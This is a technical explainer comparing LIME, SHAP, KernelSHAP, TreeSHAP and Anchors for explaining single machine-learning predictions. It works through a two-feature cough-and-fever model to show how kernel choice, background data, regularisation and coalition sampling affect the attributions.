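# Anchors, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP: how they improve on LIME and SHAP, and what they trade away

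## What are LIME and SHAP, and why did they need improving?

LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Both assign each input feature a number, called its *attribution*, that measures how much the feature contributed to the prediction. For example, if a bank's model scores a loan applicant as risky, the explanation might attribute most of the score to a low income and a little to a short employment history. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) appeared in 2016, and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017.

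A *local* explanation covers one prediction and inputs close to it, while a global one describes the whole model. A *model-agnostic* method needs only the model's outputs on inputs that the analyst chooses, so the same code works on a neural network, a forest of decision trees or a commercial system queried over the internet. LIME is model-agnostic, and so is KernelSHAP, the general-purpose way of estimating SHAP's numbers. TreeSHAP computes these numbers exactly but works only on decision trees. Anchors gives an if-then rule instead of numbers.

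Explaining single predictions can reveal problems that a model's accuracy doesn't show. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of unseen posts correctly, but LIME's explanation of one prediction put the weight on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

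### A model small enough to check by hand

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares explanation methods on two tiny decision trees with two yes/no features, cough and fever. The output of the second tree, Model B, can be read as a risk score. It is 90 for a patient with both symptoms, 10 for a patient with only a cough, and 0 for everyone else. The four possible patients are equally common in the data, so the average score is (90 + 10 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 25. Suppose a patient has both symptoms and therefore a score of 90. How much of that score is due to the cough, and how much to the fever?

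There is no obvious answer, because 80 of the 90 points appear only when the two symptoms occur together. Any method that gives each feature one number has to allocate those 80 points somehow, and LIME and SHAP do it differently.

### How LIME works

LIME first rewrites the input *x* as a string of ones, one for each component that a reader would recognise: a word in a text, say, or a patch of similar neighbouring pixels in an image. It then makes altered copies by switching some of the ones to zero, which means deleting those words or greying out those patches, and runs the model *f* on every copy. (For tables of numbers it draws a new value for each feature from a normal distribution with that feature's mean and spread in the training data.) Each copy *z* gets a weight that falls with its distance *D* from the original,

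$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right),$$

where the *kernel width* σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Finally LIME fits a simple model *g*, normally a linear one, to the outputs it has collected. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; L(f,g,\pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad L = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

where *z'* is the string of ones and zeros that describes the copy *z*. The first term penalises *g* for departing from *f* near *x*. The second penalises it for being complicated, and Ribeiro and colleagues simply forbid more than *K* non-zero coefficients. Finding the best *K* features exactly is intractable, so they let the lasso (a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero) choose the features and then set the coefficients by least squares. The cost depends on the number of copies and the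 speed of the model, and the size of the dataset does not enter. With 5,000 copies, a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while an image classifier took about ten minutes.

Model B has only four possible copies, so the whole calculation is short enough to do on paper. Here "absent" means that the symptom is switched to "no", each copy is counted once, and *D* is the straight-line distance between the strings of ones and zeros. This gives the following fit:

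| Kernel width σ | Cough | Fever | Output of *g* for the patient (true output 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.6 | 78.6 | 90.0 |
| 1 | 68.5 | 58.5 | 84.2 |
| 5 | 50.8 | 40.8 | 70.8 |

Cough stays 10 points ahead of fever throughout, but nearly everything else depends on σ, including whether *g* reproduces the prediction it is supposed to explain.

### Where LIME falls short

LIME has no theory for choosing the width σ. The standard Python code for tabular data uses 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* finds no reason for the 0.75 and suggests trying several widths to see whether the explanations make sense. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, tried this on a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) for a standard wine dataset. At a width of 0.1 all the coefficients vanished, and moving from 0.75 to 100 changed the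 order of the features. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) derived an explicit formula for the fitted model and proved that a coefficient can cancel out to zero at certain widths. A user who sees a zero will read it as "this feature does not matter", but it may only be a result of the chosen width. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists the choice of width as a weakness of LIME, especially when there are many features.

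The spread of the altered copies can also determine whether the explanation is local at all. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, built artificial data in which a tree divides the inputs into six regions and a different set of features determines the label in each. They trained a random forest on the data, ran LIME 100 times on one point in each region and recorded the top three features every time. LIME mostly returned the features that separate the regions, and in three of the six regions these displaced the features that mattered there. When Zhang and colleagues cut the spread of the copies to a tenth at one of the points, LIME returned the right local features.

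LIME's explanations can also vary between runs because the copies are random. Ribeiro and colleagues thought LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise", since distant copies get little weight. Later measurements are mixed. In the artificial data just described, different runs could select different features for the same point. On a model that Zhang and colleagues trained to mimic COMPAS, an American score for the risk of reoffending, LIME kept selecting the same five features over 50 runs. On images, *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 pictures and compared the rankings of the ten most important patches. Agreement averaged 0.889 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

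In the most careful comparison of LIME with SHAP, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) explained a random forest's income predictions for 120 people in US census data. Two LIME runs on the same person gave feature rankings with a median correlation of 0.944, against 0.997 for KernelSHAP. Age's share of the total attribution changed about five times as much between LIME runs as between KernelSHAP runs. But LIME used 5,000 altered copies per explanation, while KernelSHAP used 1,500 feature subsets with 40 filled-in rows each, or 60,000 model evaluations, so some of the gap is surely due to the extra computation. More copies can fix LIME's sampling noise, but they don't make its choice of σ any less arbitrary.

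Using more copies also won't help a linear model fit a curved function. Patel measured how well LIME's linear model fitted the forest's outputs in the neighbourhood. The median R², the share of the weighted variation that the fit accounts for, was 0.545, and a fifth of the explanations fell below 0.5. Switching on LIME's default grouping of numbers into bins raised the median to about 0.62.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who created LIME, were most concerned that a LIME explanation does not state where it applies. Their paper *Anchors* (2018) gives the example of a model that classifies the sentiment of reviews. For a sentence containing "not bad", LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight, which is correct for that sentence. A reader who applies this to a sentence containing "not good" will get the model's behaviour backwards. The weights are valid in some region around the first sentence,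 but the reader cannot see where that region ends, and people cannot judge distances between altered sentences by eye.

### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP uses a method from cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. For a prediction, the players are the features. A *coalition* is a subset *S* of features treated as known while the others are treated as missing. The *value function* *v*(*S*) is the model's prediction when only the features in *S* are observed (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so *v* always includes a rule for filling them in. People disagree about the right rule when features are correlated. The features in Model B are uncorrelated, so one can average the model's output over the patients who match the known values.

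| Known features | Matching outputs | *v* |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90, 10, 0, 0 | 25 |
| cough | 90, 10 | 50 |
| fever | 90, 0 | 45 |
| cough and fever | 90 | 90 |

A feature's *marginal contribution* is the amount by which *v* rises when the feature joins a coalition. Learn of the cough first, and the score rises from 25 to 50, a contribution of 25; the fever then takes it from 50 to 90, a contribution of 40. In the other order the fever contributes 20 (from 25 to 45) and the cough 45 (from 45 to 90). Neither order has a better claim than the other. The *Shapley value* is the average over both:

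- cough: (25 + 45) / 2 = 35
- fever: (20 + 40) / 2 = 30

Together they add up to 65, the difference between the average output of 25 and the patient's 90. These figures can't be compared directly with the LIME figures, because "absent" meant "unknown" here and "no" in the LIME calculation.

With *M* features there are *M*! orders. Since a feature's contribution depends only on which features came before it, and not on their sequence, one can group the orders by coalition. With *N* as the set of all features, this gives the usual formula:

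$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before feature *i*. For Model B, *S* is either empty or contains only the other feature, and the fraction is 1/2 in both cases.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. To justify using this average rather than any other, they start from three properties that they think an attribution should have.

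- *Local accuracy*: the attributions plus a base value add up to the prediction. For the patient, 25 + 35 + 30 = 90.
- *Missingness*: a feature that is missing from the input in the first place gets zero.
- *Consistency*: if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same for every coalition, its attribution does not fall.

A method can easily violate consistency, even though the property seems obvious. Lundberg and colleagues compare two models. Model A outputs 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. Model B adds 10 points to that output whenever the patient has a cough. Fever's contributions are 20 and 40 in both models, while cough's rise from 20 and 40 in A to 25 and 45 in B. The Shapley value of fever therefore stays at 30, and that of cough rises from 30 to 35. An older method for trees, which they call Saabas after its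 author, follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each change in the average output to the feature at that split. Model A's tree splits on fever first and Model B's on cough first, so the method gives cough 40 points in A and 25 in B. Cough gets less credit in B, where it matters more, purely because of its position in the tree.

Lundberg and Lee show that among all methods that explain a prediction as a base value plus one number per feature, only the Shapley values have all three properties. (The core of the proof is a 1985 result in game theory by Peyton Young.) The theorem holds for a given value function. Changing the rule for missing features changes that function, and a different set of Shapley values is then the only one with all three properties.

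The theorem also shows more precisely what is wrong with LIME's kernel. A linear LIME explanation is also a base value plus one number per feature, so if those numbers are not the Shapley values of the function it fits, it must break local accuracy or consistency. In the LIME table above, local accuracy fails because the fitted model gives the patient 84.2 instead of 90 at a width of 1. In an earlier short paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) compared LIME's kernel with their own on a decision tree with ten features. Changing the kernel reversed the direction of some estimated effects.

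### The price of the formula

The Shapley sum becomes impractical to compute directly as the number of features grows, because it needs *v* for every coalition. Each feature is either in a coalition or out of it, so *M* features form 2^*M* coalitions. Model B needs four values of *v*, and the census model, with 12 features, needs 4,096. Filling in the missing features from 40 reference rows each time brings the census model's total to 163,840 model evaluations for one person, which is slow but possible. With 30 features there are more than a billion coalitions, and with 100 there are about 1.3 × 10^30, far too many for any computer to evaluate.

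Decision trees offer a faster way to compute each *v*(*S*), without filled-in rows. The method starts at the top of the tree. Where the tree branches on a known feature, the method follows the patient's branch. Where the tree branches on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights their results by the share of training data that went each way. With only the fever known, Model B's tree splits half and half on cough, and the two halves lead to 90 and 0, so *v*(*S*) is 45. But the method still has to repeat this walk for every coalition. For *T* trees with at most *L* leaves each, Lundberg and colleagues give its running time as on the order of *TL*2^*M*, which is still exponential in *M*.

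### Which method came when

The paper that introduced SHAP also introduced KernelSHAP, as the way to estimate SHAP values for an arbitrary model, so KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and Anchors are not three successive repairs to LIME and SHAP. KernelSHAP improves on LIME by keeping its regression and replacing the hand-picked kernel with one that follows from the three properties. That kernel had already appeared in Lundberg and Lee's short paper of November 2016.

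Lundberg and Lee (2017) published a first version of TreeSHAP within months, in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, which used an earlier form of the cough-and-fever trees. A fuller paper with Erion followed in 2018. TreeSHAP was designed to reduce the exponential time needed to compute SHAP values, but only for trees.

Anchors also goes back to November 2016, to a short paper by LIME's three authors. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ask how well a person can predict a model's behaviour after reading an explanation. They consider how often the person feels able to predict (coverage), how often the prediction is right (precision), and how much effort it takes. They criticise LIME mainly on coverage and effort, because it doesn't state which cases its weights apply to, and applying them to a new case requires arithmetic. The full Anchors paper of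 2018 limits model calls to make the search for rules feasible, but it did not aim to reduce the computation needed for explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues report that each explanation takes a few seconds to a few minutes. They tested the rules against LIME and against no explanation, but did not include SHAP in their experiments.

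## How does KernelSHAP turn Shapley values into a regression?

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear regression to the value function *v*. LIME uses the same kind of regression, and Lundberg and Lee asked which settings would make LIME's fit return the Shapley values.

### The settings that give Shapley values

LIME leaves three things open: how to measure the error of the fit, how to weight the altered copies, and how to penalise complexity. Lundberg and Lee proved that the fit returns the Shapley values if the error is squared, there is no penalty, and each coalition of *s* out of *M* features gets the weight

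$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\, s\,(M-s)}.$$

These weights are the *Shapley kernel*. The binomial coefficient in the denominator is the number of coalitions of size *s*. The regression then looks for the base value φ₀ and the attributions φᵢ that minimise

$$\sum_{S \subseteq N} \pi(|S|)\,\Bigl(v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2.$$

The kernel has no width σ, so the analyst has nothing to tune. The factor *M* − 1 scales all the weights equally, so it doesn't affect the regression's solution.

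The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite. A regression must fit points of infinite weight exactly, so these two coalitions act as constraints. The empty coalition forces φ₀ to equal *v*(∅), the average output. The full coalition enforces local accuracy, which means that the base value and the attributions must add up to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee suggest using the two constraints to eliminate two of the unknowns before solving. Another option is to replace infinity with a large number, such as the 10,000 used in a demonstration notebook from the SHAP project.

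The theorem is older than SHAP. Lundberg and Lee say in a footnote that, while preparing their paper, they discovered a parallel result in econometrics, published by Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau in 1988. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) credits the theorem to the 1988 paper. In its geometric description, the Shapley values define the linear function closest to *v*, with distance measured by the kernel, among all those that satisfy the two constraints.

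### Model B as a regression

For the patient with both symptoms, the values of *v* were 25 with nothing known, 50 with only the cough known, 45 with only the fever known, and 90 with both. Let *a* be the attribution of the cough and *b* that of the fever. The constraints set the base value to 25 and require *a* + *b* = 65. That leaves two coalitions to fit, each with a weight of 1/2. The fit should have 25 + *a* close to 50 and 25 + *b* close to 45, so it minimises

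$$(a-25)^2 + (b-20)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad a+b=65.$$

Without the constraint, the attributions would be 25 for the cough and 20 for the fever, which add up to 20 points less than the required 65. Both coalitions have the same weight, so adding 10 to each attribution makes up the shortfall with the smallest squared error. This gives 35 for the cough and 30 for the fever, the same numbers as averaging over the two orders.

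The fitted line misses both points in between. It predicts 60 when only the cough is known, where *v* is 50, and 55 when only the fever is known, where *v* is 45. The theorem guarantees that the coefficients are Shapley values. It doesn't guarantee that a straight line describes the model well, and KernelSHAP is no better than LIME in this respect.

### Why the smallest and largest coalitions count most

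With four features, the weights are as follows. The last column shows LIME's weights at a width of 1, calculated as for Model B.

| Known features | Number of coalitions | Shapley weight of each | Total for this size | LIME weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | infinite | 0.02 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/8 | 3/4 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 1 | infinite | infinite | 1.00 |

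LIME gives a sample more weight the closer it is to the original input. The Shapley kernel is symmetric, so a coalition with only one known feature counts as much as one with all but one feature known. KernelSHAP therefore relies heavily on inputs in which almost every feature has been replaced, and it isn't local in LIME's sense of staying close to the input.

The difference in weight between coalitions of different sizes grows quickly with the number of features. With 30 features, a coalition of one has about 40 million times the weight of a coalition of 15. But there are 155 million coalitions of 15, so together they have about an eighth of the total weight of the 30 single-feature coalitions.

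Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, the manual page for another Python implementation, gives an informal reason for this pattern. We learn most about a feature by observing it alone, or by removing it while keeping all the others. In a medium-sized coalition, its effect is mixed with the effects of many other features.

In least squares, a group of data points has more influence on a slope if the points have more weight or if their inputs vary more. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) gives the variation for coalitions of size *s* as proportional to *s*(*M* − *s*), which is largest for mid-sized coalitions. The total kernel weight of all coalitions of size *s* is (*M* − 1)/[*s*(*M* − *s*)]. When the two are multiplied, *s* cancels, so every coalition size has the same influence on the attributions. For four features, the products are 1 × 3, 3/4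 × 4 and 1 × 3, which all equal 3.

Once *s* has cancelled, the solution of the regression becomes simple:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M}\Bigl[v(N)-v(\varnothing)+\sum_{s=1}^{M-1}\bigl(\bar v_s^{\,\text{with } i}-\bar v_s^{\,\text{without } i}\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The barred terms are the average values of the coalitions of size *s* that contain feature *i* and of those that don't. This formula is the Shapley formula with its terms regrouped. In a random order, a feature is equally likely to be in any position, so Shapley's average also gives every coalition size the same influence. For the cough in Model B, the formula gives (65 + 50 − 45)/2 = 35.

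With two features, any weights that treat the two single-feature coalitions alike give 35 and 30, so it takes a third feature to show what the Shapley kernel contributes. If the data also record whether the patient has blue eyes, which Model B ignores and which is unrelated to the symptoms, the Shapley kernel gives 35 to the cough, 30 to the fever and 0 to eye colour. Keeping both constraints but weighting the other six coalitions as LIME does at a width of 1 gives 36.5 to the cough, 31.5 to the fever and −3.1 to eye colour. These values still add up to 65, but eye colour now appears to lower the patient's risk even though the model never uses it.

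### The algorithm step by step

The theorem needs *v* for all 2^*M* coalitions, so by itself it saves nothing. KernelSHAP saves work by fitting the regression to a sample.

1. **Find the two fixed points.** KernelSHAP runs the model on the background data, a set of reference rows, and averages the outputs to get *v*(∅). It runs the model once on the input itself to get *v*(*N*).

2. **Choose the coalitions.** In the basic version, KernelSHAP draws a size *s* with probability proportional to 1/[*s*(*M* − *s*)] and then picks *s* features at random. Each coalition then turns up in proportion to its kernel weight, so the regression can simply count how often it was drawn.

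3. **Fill in the missing features and query the model.** For each coalition, KernelSHAP copies every background row, overwrites the known features with the values from the input, runs the model on all the copies and averages the outputs. This treats the missing features as independent of the known ones. In Model B, with the four possible patients as background data and only the cough known, the copies score 90, 10, 90 and 10, so *v* is 50.

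4. **Solve the constrained least squares.** Write each sampled coalition as a column *z* of ones and zeros. Let *A* be the average of *zz*ᵀ over the sample, and *b* the average of *z* times (*v*(*z*) − *v*(∅)). Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write the solution as

$$\hat\phi = A^{-1}\Bigl(b - \mathbf{1}\,\frac{\mathbf{1}^{\top}A^{-1}b - v(N)+v(\varnothing)}{\mathbf{1}^{\top}A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}\Bigr).$$

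The product *A*⁻¹*b* is the fit without the sum constraint, and the rest of the formula distributes whatever is missing from the total among the features. For Model B, *A*⁻¹*b* is (25, 20), and the correction adds 10 to each value.

The SHAP library, the Python package based on Lundberg and Lee's paper, chooses its coalitions less randomly. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (Olsen and Jullum, 2024) describes how the library starts with the smallest and largest coalitions and moves towards the middle sizes. If the budget is big enough that random sampling would be expected to draw every coalition of a given size, the library includes them all with their exact kernel weights. It samples the rest, usually adding the complement of each coalition it draws.

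Olsen and Jullum give an example with 10 features and a budget of 100 coalitions. Any given one-feature coalition would turn up about once in 51 draws. Because the budget is larger than 51, the library includes all 20 coalitions of sizes one and nine. Including all those of sizes two and eight would require a remaining budget of about 248, but only 80 is left, so the library samples 80 coalitions from sizes two to eight. The 20 fixed coalitions carry 39% of the total kernel weight, and the sampled ones share the other 61% according to how often they were drawn.

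KernelSHAP can evaluate the coalitions in parallel because none of them depends on another's result. With a few dozen features, the final regression is quick to solve, and nearly all the time goes into running the model.

### What one explanation costs

The number of model evaluations is roughly the number of coalitions times the number of background rows. The library uses 2*M* + 2,048 coalitions by default, according to the SHAP package's current documentation. For a model with 30 features and 100 background rows, that means 2,108 coalitions and 210,800 evaluations per explanation, plus 101 for the two fixed points. At one millisecond per row, explaining one prediction takes about three and a half minutes, and explaining a thousand takes about two and a half days.

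These 2,108 are about two in every million possible coalitions. The library's selection rule fully covers only sizes one and 29, which have 60 coalitions between them, and samples from the other sizes.

The default budget hardly grows with the number of features. A model with 100 features gets 2,248 coalitions, only 140 more than a model with 30. The running time stays almost flat because the sample covers a smaller share of the possible coalitions, and the default doesn't adjust for the loss of accuracy. A model with 11 features has 2,046 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, and the default budget of 2,070 covers them all. With 11 features or fewer, KernelSHAP can therefore calculate the Shapley values exactly for the given background data. With more features it has to estimate them. Covert and Lee prove that the estimates converge to the true values as the sample grows, but the speed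 depends on the model.

The easiest way to reduce the number of model evaluations is to use fewer background rows. Seldon's implementation warns users who supply more than 300 rows, and the SHAP documentation suggests summarising a large dataset by clustering or using a single reference row. With 30 features, a single row would reduce the number of evaluations from 210,800 to 2,108, but it would also change *v*, and therefore the Shapley values. If the only background row for Model B is a patient with neither symptom, *v* becomes 0 when nothing is known, 10 when only the cough is known, 0 when only the fever is known and 90 when both are known. The attributions are then 50 for the cough and 40 for the fever, instead of 35 and 30. Both pairs are correct, but the first compares the patient with a healthy patient and the second with the average patient.

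### Does the regression need fewer model calls?

Before KernelSHAP, the usual way to estimate Shapley values for an arbitrary model was *Shapley sampling*. It draws random feature orders and averages the marginal contributions of one feature at a time. Each marginal contribution requires two values of *v* and is used to estimate only that feature's Shapley value. KernelSHAP's regression uses every value of *v* to estimate all *M* attributions, so it should need fewer model calls.

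Lundberg and Lee tested this in 2017 on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its input features and one that used only 3 of 100. For a single input to each tree, they estimated one feature's attribution with KernelSHAP, Shapley sampling and the public LIME code. They repeated this 200 times for each of several numbers of model evaluations and plotted the 10th and 90th percentiles of the estimates. KernelSHAP needed fewer evaluations than Shapley sampling to reach a given accuracy. LIME's estimates could differ substantially from the SHAP values, as expected from a regression with different weights.

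The experiment covers only two trees, with one input to each and one feature per input, so it illustrates the advantage but doesn't show how large it usually is. Lundberg and Lee also ran KernelSHAP with a lasso, and they report that the gain was greatest with such regularisation. A tree that ignores 97 of its 100 features is close to ideal for a lasso. Some of the measured advantage therefore comes from the lasso, which the theorem doesn't allow.

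### What regularisation does to the guarantee

To return exact Shapley values, the regression must include every coalition and use no regularisation, according to *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026). Sampling coalitions makes the estimates approximate, but a larger sample brings them closer to the exact values. A larger sample doesn't necessarily remove the error introduced by regularisation.

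The SHAP library selects features with an L1 (lasso) penalty, then refits them without it so that their attributions don't shrink towards zero. Every other feature gets zero, and the two constraints still hold. Suppose the selection step keeps only the cough in Model B. The constraint on the sum then gives the cough all 65 points, and the fever gets nothing, although its Shapley value is 30. The numbers still add up to the prediction, so checking the sum won't reveal the problem.

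This matters because the library regularises by default. The old default selected features only if the sample covered less than 20% of the possible coalitions, which with the standard budget meant models with 14 or more features. Since version 0.47.0, the default has been to keep ten features. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date that version to 5 March 2025 and don't list the new default among its breaking changes. A user who explains a 30-feature model with the standard settings therefore gets at least 20 attributions of zero, even if the model uses those features.

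Feature selection makes sense when only a few features matter, as in the 100-feature tree, because the regression no longer has to estimate dozens of near-zero values from a small sample. But when many features each contribute a little, it assigns the dropped features' credit to the ones it keeps. Users of the SHAP library can avoid this by setting the number of features to keep equal to the model's total, and users of Seldon's implementation can turn off the penalty.

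## How many model calls does KernelSHAP need?

The number of model calls KernelSHAP needs depends on the model. A small sample of coalitions leaves *sampling error*, the gap between the estimated attributions and the Shapley values that the regression would return from all 2^*M* coalitions. More calls shrink this gap, but they can't show whether those Shapley values are the right quantity to estimate. In Model B, changing only the background data moved the cough's value from 35 to 50, and a larger sample only brings the estimate closer to the value for the chosen data.

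With two features, the sampling error disappears once KernelSHAP has drawn both single-feature coalitions. Adding eye colour again as a third feature, which the model ignores, gives six coalitions between the empty and the full one, all equally likely to be drawn. Suppose KernelSHAP draws only "cough" and "fever", for which *v* is 50 and 45. The regression gives 25 to the cough and 20 to the fever, and the sum constraint leaves 20 points for eye colour, which should get 0. If KernelSHAP instead draws "cough" and "cough and fever", the cough gets 25, the fever 40 and eye colour 0.

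### Bias, variance and when to stop

An estimator's error over many runs has two parts. *Bias* is the difference between the average estimate and the true value, and *variance* measures how widely the estimates scatter around that average.

KernelSHAP estimates both the matrix *A* and the vector *b* from the sampled coalitions. Each estimate is right on average, but *A*⁻¹*b* may not be. The convergence that Covert and Lee proved makes KernelSHAP statistically *consistent*, but it may still be biased at a given sample size. They also built a provably unbiased version, which calculates *A* exactly from the known probability of drawing each coalition and estimates only *b*.

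Covert and Lee compared the original KernelSHAP with the unbiased version by explaining one prediction from census income data 250 times with each. Nearly all the error in both versions was variance, and the original had much less. They then repeated the comparison on 100 predictions from each of three datasets, using 256 samples per estimate. On the census data, the average variance was 0.0208 for the unbiased version and 0.0007 for the original. On German credit data, it was 0.2561 for the unbiased version and 0.0002 for the original. The original's measured bias rounded to zero on all three datasets, so the lack of a proof that it is unbiased matters little in practice.

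An additive model shows why the original does better. If *v* is a sum of separate feature effects, the sampled *b* equals the sampled *A* times the Shapley values. The errors in *A* and *b* then cancel, and the original returns the exact answer from any sample large enough for *A* to have an inverse. The unbiased version combines a sampled *b* with the exact *A*, so the error in *b* remains in the estimate.

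Covert and Lee proved that the variance of unbiased KernelSHAP's estimates falls in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of sampled coalitions, and observed the same rate for the original version. The typical error therefore falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many coalitions, and one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many.

This rate also gives a stopping rule. Covert and Lee suggest sampling until the largest standard deviation of any attribution is below a chosen fraction *t* of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions:

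$$\max_i \hat\sigma_i < t\,\bigl(\max_i\hat\phi_i-\min_i\hat\phi_i\bigr).$$

The gap for the three features above is 35 points, so with *t* = 0.01, sampling would stop once every standard deviation was below 0.35 points. *Improving KernelSHAP* estimates the standard deviations for the original KernelSHAP by splitting the sample into small batches, solving the regression in each, and scaling the variance between batches down to the full sample size. The standard deviations can also be used to predict how much longer to run. If the largest is 4% of the gap after 1,000 coalitions, reaching 1% will take about 16,000 in total. In the paper's tests, these forecasts were too high at first and improved as sampling went on.

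The standard deviations also give confidence intervals, which the original KernelSHAP did not offer. These intervals cover only sampling error, so a narrow interval around 35 for the cough doesn't rule out 50, which is the answer for different background data.

### Why sampling in pairs works

*Paired sampling* means that whenever KernelSHAP draws a coalition, it also evaluates the complement, the coalition of all the other features. Covert and Lee tested it on 100 predictions from each of four datasets. Without pairing, KernelSHAP needed on average about nine times as many samples to reach the same accuracy. The ratio was 12.7 on the census data, 7.4 on bank marketing, 13.7 on German credit and 2.5 on breast cancer. Pairing also helped the unbiased version, but it still needed 40 to 422 times as many samples as the original with pairing.

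The saving comes from the sum constraint. A coalition *S* gives the regression a target for the total attribution of its features, *v*(*S*) − *v*(∅). Its complement *T* gives a second target for the same total, *v*(*N*) − *v*(*T*), because all the attributions together must equal *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅). The two have equal weight, so the pair's joint target is their average:

$$\tfrac12\bigl[v(S)-v(\varnothing)+v(N)-v(T)\bigr].$$

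The complement of "cough" is "fever and eye colour". The cough contributes 25 points when it comes first and 45 when it comes last, so the joint target for this pair is (25 + 45)/2 = 35. The pair that starts from "fever" gives 30 in the same way, which leaves 0 for eye colour. These two pairs give all three Shapley values exactly, while "cough" and "fever" without their complements gave eye colour 20 points.

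This works because Model B's only complication is an interaction between two features. If *c* and *f* are 1 when the cough and the fever are known and 0 otherwise, *v* is 25 + 25*c* + 20*f* + 20*cf*. A straight line can't fit the product *cf*. But only the difference between a coalition and its complement affects the joint target, and in that difference the product becomes

$$cf-(1-c)(1-f)=c+f-1,$$

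which is a straight line. Products of three features don't simplify in this way, so models with such interactions still have sampling error.

*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) proves that paired KernelSHAP returns exactly the same attributions as a regression on the same pairs that also includes a term for every product of two features, provided the sample is large enough to determine all those terms. With 30 features, KernelSHAP gets the benefit of 435 product terms without fitting them. This equivalence holds for any model, but the estimates are exact Shapley values only if the model has no interactions of three or more features. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) had already covered that special case.

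The same paper measured the effect of pairing with the number of coalitions held fixed. On a health survey with 79 features, using 3,174 coalitions, pairing cut KernelSHAP's mean squared error from 0.012 to 0.0026. On crime data with 101 features, using 6,188 coalitions, it cut the error from 3.5 to 0.57.

Pairing can also make the estimates worse. Li, Yu and Low (2026) worked out in *Adalina* exactly when this happens for estimators that take a plain average over coalitions, such as Covert and Lee's unbiased version. Pairing is sure to help if the product of *v*(*S*) and *v* of the complement is positive on average, as it is when the model outputs probabilities. If the output can be positive or negative, pairing may increase the error, and it did in some of their tests. For estimators that fit a regression, Fumagalli and colleagues note in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* that pairing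 halves the number of independently drawn coalitions, but it still lowered the error on every dataset in their tests with 10,000 coalitions. Users of the SHAP library already get most of this benefit because the library usually adds the complements automatically.

### Drawing the coalitions differently

Christopher Musco and R. Teal Witter's Leverage SHAP (2025) keeps KernelSHAP's regression but samples coalitions with different probabilities. A *leverage score* measures how strongly one data point can influence a regression. For KernelSHAP, a coalition's score is one divided by the number of coalitions of its size, so the scores for each size add up to the same total. Leverage SHAP therefore draws every size equally often and weights the regression to correct for this. With 30 features, KernelSHAP's basic sampling takes 26% of its draws from the 60 coalitions of size one or 29, compared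 with 7% for Leverage SHAP.

The method comes with a guarantee, which Fumagalli, Witter and Musco restate. Take *M* features and, up to a constant factor,

$$M\log\frac{M}{\delta}+\frac{M}{\epsilon\delta}$$

coalitions. Then with probability 1 − δ, the fitted line's weighted squared error is at most 1 + ε times that of the best possible line. The required number grows only slightly faster than *M*.

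The guarantee is about the fit, but it also bounds the error in the attributions. With the Shapley kernel, the squared error in the attributions is proportional to the extra squared error of the fitted line, so it is at most ε times the misfit of the best line, again up to a factor. If a model is nearly additive, the best line fits well and a small sample of coalitions is enough. Strong interactions make the best line fit badly, so the same number of coalitions gives a much weaker guarantee.

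### Fitting something better than a line

Several newer estimators reduce this misfit by replacing the linear model with a more flexible function whose Shapley values are easy to compute. RegressionMSR (Witter and colleagues, 2025) trains decision trees to predict *v* from the string of ones and zeros that describes a coalition, then uses TreeSHAP to compute the trees' Shapley values exactly. The trees can differ from *v* however many coalitions one samples, so the method also estimates the Shapley values of the remainder, *v* minus the trees' prediction. It does this by averaging over the sampled coalitions, and adds the result to the trees' values. This correction makes the method consistent, and the sampling noise depends on the size of the remainder instead of the size of *v*.

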